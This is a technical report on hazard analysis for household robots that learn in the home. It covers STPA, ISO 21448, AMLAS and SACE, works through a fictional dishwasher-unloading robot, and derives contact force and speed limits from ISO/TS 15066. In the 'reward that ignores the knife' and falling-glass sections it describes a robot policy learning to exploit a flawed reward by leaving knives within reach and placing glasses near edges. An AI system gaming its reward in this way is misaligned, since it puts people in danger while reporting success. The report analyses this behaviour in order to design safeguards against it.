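If a new policy uses the same sensors and gives the same kinds of command as the old one, the control structure stays the same, so STPA seems to depend less on a fixed design than FMEA does. But Senczyszyn (2025) argued in a set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning. An analyst can examine the separate parts of an ordinary control system that do jobs such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, but a policy trained as one neural network has no such parts.

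The objection applies mainly to the fourth step. An analyst who doesn't know how the network makes decisions can still see that releasing the mug too early is dangerous, but may be unable to explain why the network would do so.

The second test is harder for STPA, which needs a complete list of commands. A list of motor commands is complete, and learning can't add to it, but an entry such as "too much torque at the elbow" reveals little about scalds. A list of actions such as "hand over the mug" is more informative, but the robot may learn actions that aren't on it. A designer can use both levels by analysing the known actions in detail and setting fixed limits on the motor commands to cover the rest.

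STPA has another advantage for a robot that changes after sale, because the analyst can include people and companies in the control structure. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists' changes to a language model as control actions and checks them for the same kinds of error. For a household robot, the control action could be sending a new policy. A maker might send the policy while the robot is holding hot tea, send it to a robot model with weaker brakes, or delay a policy that fixes a dangerous fault. An analyst could examine in-home learning the same way, treating the learning algorithm as a controller that changes the policy.

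### STPA on a policy trained by reinforcement learning

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to policies trained by reinforcement learning, using a simulated delivery drone as their example. Because they could not divide the drone's neural network into parts, they divided its flight into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then varied the conditions and looked for unsafe actions, concentrating on obstacle avoidance.

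In calm air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs. Its success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it was 90%. The team blamed the failures mainly on avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. The success rate also left out near misses. Even in the calm runs with one tree, the drone sometimes flew closer than the permitted 0.25 metres. A household robot that succeeds at every delivery might also pass too close to a toddler.

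Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, if other conditions were close to those in training. Twenty runs are too few to support this. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% after 20 runs with no failures, or about 22% after 20 runs with one failure.

The approach does well on the fourth test. A maker could vary the floor friction, the weight of the mug and the lighting in simulation, and a computer could repeat the simulations after each fleet update at little cost. They show the conditions under which the policy fails, though not why, which partly makes up for the missing explanations. But they can miss rare cases, and a simulator may not represent a real kitchen accurately. Senczyszyn and colleagues also planned to use the results to retrain the drone with stronger winds and a penalty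 for flying too close. They gave no results for the retrained policy, so it is not yet clear how much retraining improves safety.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022), the road-vehicle standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers foreseeable misuse and the limits of a system that has no fault. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a University of York paper, describes its aim as showing that normal behaviour is safe.

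The engineers first define what the system should do and where. They then look for its limitations and the triggering conditions that turn a limitation into a danger. For example, a depth camera may not detect a glass table, so a robot that relies on it could drive into the table while carrying a full mug. The engineers estimate the risk, improve the system or restrict its use, and test it again.

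ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Known dangerous scenarios require a design change or a restriction. To find unknown ones, the engineers test the system widely before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

This is useful for a frozen policy or a fleet update. The maker can keep a library of household scenarios, run every new version through it and add a scenario after each accident or near miss. The *Safety of Autonomy* paper notes that standards of this kind generally set goals and describe assessment methods only in broad terms, so a maker would have to choose its own pass marks. A maker also can't claim that a household robot complies with a standard for road vehicles.

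In-home exploration conflicts with the purpose of ISO 21448, which is to make unknown dangerous scenarios rare before release. As under ISO 12100, engineers would have to assess the whole range of actions the robot may try, not just the policy it is sold with.

### AMLAS and SACE

AMLAS, a method from York, helps engineers build a safety case for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and does not identify the robot's hazards, so the maker first needs a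 method that does, such as STPA or ESHA.

Hawkins and colleagues focused mainly on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on a prepared set of examples before release. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions help determine the data it learns from. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the prepared datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the system, which makes it harder to tune the policy to the test.

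They tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. A HAZOP indicated that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, and this became one of three requirements. The vehicle also had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and hit an obstacle in no more than 10%. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Required | Developers' test, 1,000 random starts | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near an obstacle |
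|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed both general tests but missed two of its requirements when it started near an obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to an earlier stage. The drop to 57.6% could be chance, because the margin of error with 250 runs is about six percentage points. The increase in time spent in unsafe zones looks more serious. The passing figures are also doubtful, because the requirement set a maximum of 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the tests measured the average. A vehicle could average 15 and still spend 60 on some missions.

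Developers should test a household robot's policy in the situations that the hazard analysis predicts will be dangerous, for example with a child already beside the robot. These thresholds would be far too lenient in a home, where nobody would accept a robot that hit something on one in 10 deliveries.

A maker can repeat the later stages of AMLAS for each fleet update. When a robot learns in the home, the maker could automate some of the tests but would still have to show that they covered whatever the robot had learned.

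SACE, another York method, covers the whole autonomous system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first methodology with a detailed process for creating a safety case for such a system. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), it has eight stages and applies to complex but known operating domains. A robot's maker can know a good deal about homes in general, but not the details of each one, such as where the family keeps the bleach.

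The York paper *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* also argues that engineers can identify a system's hazards only by considering its surroundings, abilities and operating scenarios together. All three can change for a household robot. The family may move house, and the robot may learn to open drawers and start putting away laundry. A SACE safety case should therefore state which of these changes would invalidate it.

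### Imagination and missing probabilities

ESHA and STPA suit a learning robot better than the other ways of finding hazards, but both depend on the analysts' imagination. Dogramadzi and colleagues argued that ESHA's main categories are logically complete, since everything around a robot is either part of the background or a distinct object. Harper and Caleb-Solly later accepted that there was no objective proof that the full set of guidewords was complete, and they began work on a more formal classification. Even with a complete set of categories, analysts could still miss specific hazards. For example, they might consider "Animals" without thinking of a cat asleep under a blanket.

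Software can help with part of the search. In *STPA-RL* (2024), people carried out the first three steps of STPA for the safety doors on a railway platform, and a reinforcement-learning agent then searched a simulation for sequences of events that led to a hazard. The agent may find combinations that a person would miss, but it can search only the states and events in the simulation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models effective at working through STPA's checklist, though engineers still had to review the suggestions. Thomas (2024), an STPA specialist at MIT, teaches a newer way of building loss scenarios and reports eight years of testing.

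A maker could also measure how much its analysts miss. It could set aside several hundred written accounts of household injuries, complete the hazard analysis without them, and count how many of the relevant accidents the analysis had anticipated. The result would not cover dangers unique to robots, but an assessor would not have to rely only on the team's confidence in its analysis.

The other common objection is that ESHA and STPA do not produce probabilities, which a designer needs to estimate risk under ISO 12100. Berger (2024), in an STPA guide from the Finnish research centre VTT, adds a risk priority number to identify the most critical results. This number helps a team decide what to fix first, but it is not a measured accident rate.

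Harper and Caleb-Solly answer that the probabilities would be unreliable anyway. A total risk calculation is valid only if it includes every important hazard, and in an open environment nobody knows whether it does. Practical test programmes are also too short to measure very rare failures, and a simulator may leave out the conditions that cause them. Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest arguing instead that the maker has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a principle in British safety law, though they accept that the remaining risk could still be too high.

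Their answer is convincing for the robot's total risk but not for every individual hazard. Engineers can calculate how often a force limiter fails, and they need that figure to assign it a performance level. If a learned behaviour has no reliable failure rate, a maker can assume that the dangerous action will happen and base the strength of the protection on the severity of the harm.

### Which methods transfer to a learning robot

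Published comparisons offer little help in choosing between these methods, because the studies by Senczyszyn and colleagues and by Imrie and colleagues measured how well policies performed, not how many hazards each method found or missed. On the evidence available, a maker should begin with an ESHA survey of real homes and then use STPA to examine what the robot and its updates could do there. FMEA and fault trees are still the best choice for the fixed safety hardware.

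| Method | Transfers unchanged | Transfers with repair | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Lists of failures in motors, sensors and brakes | Effects of those failures, rechecked after each policy change | Finding harm when no part has failed |
| Fault trees | Analysis of fixed safety channels | Learned events, if the analyst gives them a probability of 1 | Estimating failure rates for a policy that keeps changing |
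| HAZOP and SHARD | The guidewords | Task descriptions, revised for each release | Tasks and encounters that nobody has described |
| ESHA | The survey of the home, until the home changes | Interactions, revised when the robot gains an ability | Proving that the survey is complete |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and the control structure, if sensors and commands stay the same | Loss scenarios, with repeated tests where nobody can explain the network | Listing in advance every action that the robot may invent |
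| ISO 21448 | The search for harm without a fault | Household scenarios in place of road scenarios | Relying on tests of the original policy after the robot starts exploring |
| AMLAS | Setting safety requirements before training | Training and verification plans for reinforcement learning, repeated for each release | Approving nightly in-home changes without independent verification |
| SACE | A safety case for the whole system | Descriptions of the home and the robot's abilities, with conditions that trigger a review | Homes and abilities outside those descriptions |

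## A worked hazard analysis for a robot learning to unload a dishwasher

The complete example below, written for this report, shows how STPA and an environmental survey fit together and where a learning robot causes problems for both. The robot, the family, and every number without a named source are fictional. The steps follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and several of the hazards come from real accidents and from safety advice for parents.

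The robot weighs 30 kg and has two arms on a wheeled base, so it stays upright if it loses power. It works in the kitchen of a couple who have an 18-month-old daughter and a dog, and who own a set of wine glasses. When it arrived, it could unload a dishwasher, but slowly. It sometimes tries a grip or a path it has not used before, and every night a learning process updates the robot's policy from the day's results.

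NEO weighs the same. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second, so a hand can travel 80 cm in a tenth of a second, before an adult can react. At launch, 1X did not offer NEO for a job like this. The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework* reported that the company was keeping early robots out of homes with young children. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO could not yet handle anything hot, heavy or sharp, which rules out the hot plates and knives in a dishwasher that has just finished its cycle. This example shows what a maker would have to establish before lifting these restrictions.

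### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas start by asking who has a stake in the system and what they value. The answers here give four losses:

- L1: Injury to or death of a person
- L2: Injury to or death of the dog
- L3: Damage to household property
- L4: The dishes stay in the machine

Without L4, the safest design would be a robot that never moves. The handbook also advises analysts to write down what they exclude. This analysis excludes privacy, although a kitchen robot with cameras clearly affects it.

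In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Here, the system includes the robot, its software, the dishes and the dishwasher. The child and the dog are outside it because the designer cannot control them.

- H1: The robot presses on or strikes a person or animal with more than the permitted force (L1, L2)
- H2: A sharp item is within reach of a child or the dog (L1, L2)
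- H3: A breakable item has no secure support (L1, L2, L3)
- H4: The dishwasher stands open with nobody attending it (L1, L2)
- H5: The robot cannot finish the job (L4)

H2 has happened without a robot. Snopes describes the death of a girl who tripped and fell onto a knife while playing near an open dishwasher that her grandmother was unloading. Parental supervision is therefore a poor main defence, since an adult was present and doing the job herself. H4 takes account of a dishwasher manual in which Asko tells owners to keep small children away from the open machine because detergent may remain inside.

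Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard excludes any state that the system must normally be in to do its job. A robot that learns every night starts every morning with a policy nobody has tested, so running one does not count as a sixth hazard. The analysis instead treats each change of policy as a command, which may be safe or dangerous depending on when the robot receives it and what the new policy does.

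### The control structure

This kitchen has five controllers, each acting on its estimate of the current situation. One is a safety filter, a fixed component that blocks or changes unsafe commands from the policy before they reach the motors.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sets the reward; sends and withdraws policies | Logs, complaints | Near misses that nobody reports |
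| Parent | Loads the machine, shuts the kitchen gate, starts and stops the robot | Sight, sound, a phone app | What the robot is about to try |
| Learning process | Changes the policy each night; decides when the robot tries something new | Rewards and records of each attempt | Anything that happens after an attempt ends |
| Policy | Moves the base, arms and hands | Cameras, joint sensors, force sensors | Anything hidden from the cameras |
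| Safety filter | Passes, weakens or blocks motor commands | Its own force and distance sensors, a switch on the gate | What an object is |

Few analysts have modelled the learning process separately. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 studies and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation. They added control loops for data collection and training, because a failure may originate there and its cause may not be apparent from the failure alone. In the drone method from Senczyszyn and colleagues, engineers retrain the policy between rounds of analysis, but in this kitchen the robot's policy changes overnight with no engineer involved.

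There is precedent for including the parent too. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applied STPA to the mistakes a person might make when a robot hands over medicine. A line from the parent to the robot means only that the parent can give a command. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone will give it or that the robot will obey.

Setting out the structure shows two flaws. First, both the maker and the learning process can replace the policy, so an update from the maker could erase what the robot has learned about a wobbly shelf. Second, the learning process gets no feedback after an attempt ends.

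### Unsafe control actions

Each unsafe control action names a controller, a type of error, a command, the circumstances that make the command dangerous and the resulting hazard. The circumstances must be the actual conditions, even if the policy perceives them wrongly. "The policy opens the hand because it mistakes the child for a cupboard" also gives the cause of the action, which belongs in the next step of the analysis.

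| No. | Controller | Kind of error | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Policy | Not given | Does not stop the arm when the child reaches into the rack | H1 |
| U2 | Policy | Given wrongly | Puts a knife on the worktop where the child can reach it | H2 |
| U3 | Policy | Wrong time | Lets go of a glass before its whole foot is on the worktop | H3 |
| U4 | Policy | Wrong duration | Keeps lowering the dishwasher door after it touches the dog | H1 |
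| U5 | Learning process | Given wrongly | Calls for an untried grip on a wine glass while the dog is lying underneath | H3 |
| U6 | Learning process | Wrong duration | Keeps the robot exploring after a glass has broken | H2, H3 |
| U7 | Learning process | Wrong time | Changes the policy while the robot is holding a glass | H3 |
| U8 | Learning process | Given wrongly | Installs a policy that is faster because it leaves knives out | H2 |
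| U9 | Maker | Not given | Does not withdraw a policy after reports of glasses left near edges | H3 |
| U10 | Parent | Not given | Does not shut the gate before the robot starts | H1, H2 |
| U11 | Parent | Wrong time | Stops the robot halfway through and leaves the room | H4, H5 |
| U12 | Safety filter | Given wrongly | Stops the robot with the door down and the knives exposed as the child arrives | H2, H4 |

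U5 and U6 concern exploratory movements, and U7 to U9 concern policy updates. An analyst who modelled only the policy and the motors would have missed all five.

In U12, the safety filter creates a hazard by working as designed. The filter stops the arm so that it cannot hit the child, but the arm then cannot close the dishwasher either. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation.

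### A reward that ignores the knife

U2 and U8 can share a cause. Suppose the maker gives the robot 1 point for each item that ends up in the right place and subtracts 0.01 points for each second the job takes. There are five knives, and they belong in a latched drawer.

If the robot takes each knife straight to the drawer, the five trips add 60 seconds to the job, so it earns 5 − 0.60 = 4.40 points for the knives. If it lays them on the worktop and carries them all to the drawer together at the end, this adds only 20 seconds, and it earns 4.80 points because every knife still reaches the drawer. Learning therefore moves the policy towards the second method, which leaves knives on the worktop for an average of two minutes each.

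No part of the robot has failed, and a parent who looks in afterwards sees an empty dishwasher and a full drawer, as intended. In the handbook's terms, the policy received an unsafe input from another controller, the learning process. The learning process itself followed a flawed rule, because the maker's reward measured only where the knives ended up.

The maker could subtract another 0.01 points for every second that each knife lies within reach. Five knives within reach for 120 seconds would lose the robot 6 points, lowering the second method's score from 4.80 to −1.20. The direct route would then score higher, provided that the cameras recognise every knife, but the penalty does not rule out the second method, because an exploring robot will still sometimes try a lower-scoring one.

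Keeping the knives away from the robot is safer. Asko already tells owners in its manual to put long and sharp items in the utensil basket. If that basket had a lid the robot's hand could not open, the robot could not leave a knife out, and an adult would empty the basket.

### A dog that nobody filmed

In U4, the dog is asleep in front of the dishwasher and the robot lowers the door onto its back. The camera picture is sharp, but the policy treats the brown shape as a rug.

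The problem began with the maker's data. Staff recorded kitchen work in their own homes and shut their pets out to avoid spoiling the recordings. Engineers built the simulator from those recordings and took the test scenes from the same homes. Even 10,000 test scenes cannot show whether a policy recognises dogs if none of the scenes contains one.

Standard robustness tests may not reveal the problem either. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose adding noise to the sensors, hiding up to half of the field of view and delaying the picture by up to five frames. A tester could run all of these tests in a simulated kitchen without finding out how the policy treats a sleeping dog, if the simulation doesn't include one.

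In-home learning could make the behaviour worse. When the door touches the dog, the dog wakes up and moves, the door opens fully, and the robot earns its usual reward. After a few such mornings, the policy may push through soft resistance more readily than it did when new. The robot could then push the door against a toddler sitting in the same place.

The maker should add dogs to the training data and report the results for them separately. Other homes may have animals that the training data doesn't include, such as tortoises. A distance sensor near the floor that stops the door for any unexpected object would also work for these animals, because it doesn't need to identify them.

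### A glass that falls after the robot has left

In U3, the robot stands a wine glass on the worktop with part of its foot over the edge. The glass stays up, the camera image shows it upright, and the learning process records a success. Twenty minutes later, while the robot is charging in the hall, the child pulls on a tea towel and the glass goes over. It falls from the 90 cm high worktop to the floor in about 0.43 seconds.

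The policy may have developed this behaviour gradually. Placing a glass near the front of the worktop takes a shorter reach than placing it at the back, so it is faster and gets slightly more reward. Over several weeks, the robot could go from placing glasses 15 cm behind the edge to placing them 2 cm behind it, with every placement counted as a success.

Leveson and Thomas list this kind of cause as missing feedback. Their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes includes a related error, in which the feedback exists but is misleading. The wheel speed can briefly read zero during a skid, and the controller then wrongly treats the aircraft as stopped. An upright glass is misleading in a similar way, because it was standing when the robot looked but was not secure.

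One remedy is to delay the reward until the robot has checked the glass again. But if 2% of badly placed glasses fall within half an hour and 20% by the next morning, a half-hour delay would catch only a tenth of those falls. Measuring the glass's distance to the edge is better, because the robot can then learn that a placement is bad before anything breaks.

The handbook also covers why a correct command might go wrong in practice. For U3, the policy might choose a good spot and open the hand at the right moment, but a wet stem could stick to one finger and tip the glass. More data on where to put glasses would not prevent that.

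### Encounters outside the task

The unsafe control actions all come from the task of unloading the dishwasher, while the environmental survey starts from the kitchen. The short survey below is based on an imagined kitchen, but the robot's maker would have to visit real ones.

| Encounter | What could go wrong | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Water or broken glass on the floor | The wheels slip, or carry splinters into the room where the child crawls | Slow travel, a sensor that checks the floor, a call to an adult |
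| A chair in front of the dishwasher | The robot pushes it next to the stove, and the child climbs up | The robot waits for an adult to move it |
| Detergent under the sink | The robot knocks the cupboard door open and leaves it open | A latch the robot cannot open |
| The dog licking plates in the open rack | The robot pulls the rack while the dog's head is inside | The floor-level distance sensor |
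| A robot vacuum | It scatters broken glass or gets stuck under the base | The two machines never run at the same time |
| A visiting seven-year-old | The older child opens the gate, or gives the toddler something from the rack | The robot stops when the gate opens; an adult stays while there are visitors |

The slow travel and the floor sensor come from Dogramadzi and colleagues' robot-waiter workshop. The chair is on the list because *Kitchen*, a checklist from the US hospital Children's Minnesota, has parents check whether they keep chairs and stepstools away from the stove.

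In H2, "within reach" has to mean within reach of any child in the home, including the visiting child. Debono and Mekaoui (2020), in *Knife ingestion in an eighteen months child*, report that an 18-month-old boy swallowed a 12 cm knife while playing with his seven-year-old sister, after the two had watched sword swallowers on television. Surgeons removed it, and he had no internal injuries. A shelf that is too high for a toddler may be within easy reach of an older child, who might give the toddler what is on it.

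### Fourteen requirements

Reversing each unsafe control action gives a rule for the controller, and adding a test turns the rule into a requirement an assessor can check. The last column marks the requirements that hold whatever the policy learns, provided that neither the policy nor the learning process can alter the fixed parts.

| No. | Requirement | Test | Source | Holds whatever the policy learns? |
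|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves only while a switch shows that the kitchen gate is shut | Open the gate at 300 random moments; the robot must stop each time | U1, U10 | Yes |
| 2 | A fixed controller keeps force and speed within the limits for toddlers and dogs | Send the largest possible motor commands and measure at the hand, rack and door | U1, U4 | Yes |
| 3 | A floor-level sensor stops the base, rack and door for any unexpected object | 300 trials with dummies of toddlers and dogs, some under blankets | U4, survey | Yes |
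| 4 | Sharp items stay in a lidded basket that the robot cannot open | Apply the hand's full force to the lid from every direction | U2, U8 | Yes, if an adult puts them there |
| 5 | The robot unloads from a fixed dock, and its hand opens only in set zones at least 10 cm from any edge, once a force sensor shows that a surface carries the item | Command the hand to open at 300 points inside and outside the zones | U3, U5 | Yes, while the dock and furniture stay in place |
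| 6 | The robot explores only in a practice mode that an adult starts with a key, using plastic dishes | Try to start practice mode without the key | U5, U6 | Yes, if the adult loads only plastic |
| 7 | The robot accepts a new policy only when docked with both hands empty | Try to install one at 300 random moments | U7 | Yes |
| 8 | After any stop, the robot holds its load and sounds an alarm until an adult confirms that the dishwasher is shut | Stop it at every stage of the job | U11, U12 | Yes |
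| 9 | The maker can restore an earlier policy on every connected robot within an hour | Run a timed drill | U9 | Yes |
| 10 | The robot stops unloading if no adult has reviewed the home survey for three months | Set its clock forward | Survey | Yes |
| 11 | The reward ranks a slow run with no knife in reach above a fast run that leaves one out | Give the learning process pairs of recorded runs | U8 | No |
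| 12 | A glass earns no reward until the robot has measured its distance from the edge and checked it again the next morning | Move 50 glasses after the robot leaves, then inspect their rewards | U3 | No |
| 13 | The policy recognises dogs of different sizes, lying and standing | 300 scenes with dogs, reported separately | U4 | No |
| 14 | After a breakage, the robot stops and calls an adult | Break glasses inside and outside the camera's view | U6 | No |

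Requirements 11 and 12 are unusual because they apply to the learning process rather than the robot's movements. An assessor can check them without knowing what the robot will learn. They do not guarantee safe behaviour, because a good reward encourages it but does not enforce it.

A pass is stronger evidence for some requirements than for others. With 300 trials and no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Engineers can support the result for the gate switch with known failure rates for its parts, but for dog recognition the test may be the only evidence. If the dog is in the robot's way twice a day, a 1% failure rate means the robot fails to recognize it about once every 50 days. The test result also stops applying after one night of learning, because the robot is then using a different policy from the one tested.

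Requirement 1 serves as a factory fence for the few minutes the job takes. *Preventing Cuts*, from the US hospital Akron Children's, similarly advises parents to keep toddlers at a safe distance while they load and unload the dishwasher. But the switch doesn't detect which side of the gate the child is on. If she is behind the kitchen door when her father shuts the gate, requirement 1 doesn't protect her, and her safety depends on requirements 2 and 3.

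Requirement 5 creates a new hazard, because a hand that will not open outside its zones could trap a child's fingers. The hand therefore needs a release that an adult can pull. The release would have to work without power, and testers would need to check that the dog cannot set it off.

The fixed requirements also make the robot much less useful. An adult still has to empty the knife basket, and the robot can put dishes only where it can reach from its dock. Practice with plastic cups may teach it little about thin glass. A maker might reasonably decide to train such a robot on fleet data instead and freeze its policy before it enters the home. Requirements 6, 11 and 12 would then apply to the maker's training, while the rest would still apply in the kitchen.

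### What the analysis would still miss

Leveson and Thomas state that their four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. The claim covers the ways a command can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make it wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write the causes, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This might show, for example, that nobody has explained U9, but a reviewer would still need some other reason to think of a tortoise.

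The table also includes only commands that a person would expect. A robot rewarded for speed might learn to hold the dishwasher door open with its base, or to slide plates along the worktop instead of lifting them. The limits on force and on where the hand opens would apply to both behaviors. But a sliding plate could push a glass over the edge without the hand opening, and none of the first ten requirements would prevent that.

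The child will change as well. Within a few months she may be able to climb onto a chair or open the gate, so requirement 10 gives the survey an expiry date. She may also copy the robot by pulling the dishwasher open while it is charging, after watching it do so every morning. This hazard could arise without any faulty command in the control structure.

STPA's diagrams generally leave out physical closeness, as the handbook acknowledges. The cameras and the floor-level sensor are both half a metre from the dishwasher, so when the robot opens the door just after a hot cycle, the same cloud of steam could blind them both. The control structure shows them as separate sources of feedback, which makes them look like two independent protections for the dog.

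## Setting contact limits for children, pets and breakable objects

The dishwasher analysis requires a fixed controller to keep force and speed within the limits for toddlers and dogs, but none of the standards discussed so far gives those limits. The controller can enforce "do not hurt the child" only as a number, such as a maximum force in newtons or a maximum speed in metres per second. ISO has published such numbers for adults at work, and the designer of a household robot has to decide how far they apply in a home.

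### How ISO turned pain into force limits

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, lists the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply to each region of the body. The new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that the limits did not change. ISO 10218 does not apply to household robots, but their designers can use its method.

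Some of ISO's contact limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. ISO took others from earlier literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the limits as preliminary for that reason.

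For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot keeps pressing. ISO allows at least 280 newtons, twice as much, in a contact that lasts less than half a second, because the body tolerates a brief load better. Behrens and colleagues checked this on 112 adults of working age. They used a hand-cranked press for slow contact and a pendulum for impacts, making each swing slightly faster until the volunteer reported pain. With a blunt surface, their limits for impacts averaged 1.8 times those for slow pressure, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. Doubling the limit is therefore about right on average but too much for some parts of the body.

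Behrens and colleagues proposed an impact limit of 110 newtons for the chest, less than half of what ISO allows. This limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the people in the group would have felt some pain at that force. In their statistical model, the median threshold for an impact on the breastbone is about 56 newtons for women and 97 for men, though only 20 people took that test.

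Pain starts well before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain, and none of their own volunteers was injured. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, found that the maximum force they could bear was about four times the force at which pain began. The ISO limits therefore protect healthy adults reasonably well against injury, but none of these studies included a child or a frail 85-year-old.

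### From force to speed

A robot can measure the force of a collision only once it has hit someone, so the designer also needs a speed limit that applies beforehand. ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents skin, muscle and bone. Their combined effect in a collision is the reduced mass:

m = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

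If they meet at a relative speed v, the energy available to compress the spring is ½mv². A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(km)

Effective mass is the share of the robot's or person's mass that is involved in the collision. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying. An arm with 7 kg of moving parts that is holding a 500-gram plate therefore counts as 4 kg.

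ISO's model treats an adult chest as having an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness, k, of 25,000 newtons per metre. With a 4 kg arm, the reduced mass, m, is 3.64 kg and √(km) is about 302. Dividing a force limit by 302 gives the speed limit, which is 0.46 metres per second for 140 newtons, 0.93 for the 280 newtons allowed in brief contact, and 0.36 for the proposed limit of 110 newtons.

The table applies the same calculation to other parts of the body. The first three columns of figures come from ISO, as reproduced by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*.

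| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit for a 4 kg arm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.16 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

NEO's listed hand speed of 8 metres per second is far above all of these. At that speed, an object with an effective mass of 50 grams would reach the 280-newton limit on an adult chest. Soft, light arms help, but a robot this fast also needs a speed limit near people.

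Contact limits have to apply to human operators as well as to the robot's policy. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a Pepper robot intended for a public library had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself. Under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. The same problem could arise in a home, since 1X plans to use remote operators to help teach NEO new chores.

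### Where the model can mislead

A person standing against a wall cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite in this case, so that the reduced mass equals the robot's 4 kg. This lowers the speed limit for chest contact only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 metres per second. The choice of force limit matters more, and ISO's text is unclear about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of how people interpret the specification, found that the specification defines brief contact partly by whether the person can recoil and partly by how long the force lasts. If an arm hits someone against a kitchen cupboard, one assessor could allow 280 newtons for the first half second and another only 140. A household designer should use the lower figure, since kitchens are full of cupboards and walls.

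Force is also a poor measure of the danger from a sharp object. A robot that presses with 40 newtons over 2 cm² applies an average pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through the corner of a tray with a contact area of 0.6 cm² produces 67 newtons per square centimetre, which exceeds the limit of 50 that Behrens and colleagues proposed for slow pressure on the breastbone. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 272 newtons for a cylinder but 168 for a wedge. The force limits apply only to robots without sharp edges, so they don't cover a robot holding a fork.

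A learning robot can change several inputs to the calculation while the speed limit stays the same. It may start carrying two plates at once, moving a tray edge-first, or straightening its arm in a way that puts more weight behind the hand. Zanella and colleagues warn that ISO's simple estimate of the robot's mass is too low in some arm positions, which would make the permitted speed too high. The designer should therefore calculate one fixed limit from the heaviest permitted load and the worst arm position. That limit remains valid after the policy changes, provided the robot cannot pick up anything heavier or sharper than the designer assumed.

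### Why a child's lighter body gives the wrong answer

Suppose the arm hits a 15 kg child in the chest. ISO gives no effective mass for children, but the adult chest counts for 40 kg of a 75 kg body, and the same proportion of a 15 kg body is 8 kg. The reduced mass falls to 2.67 kg, and √(km) to 258. If the designer leaves the other adult values unchanged, the speed limit rises from 0.46 to 0.54 metres per second.

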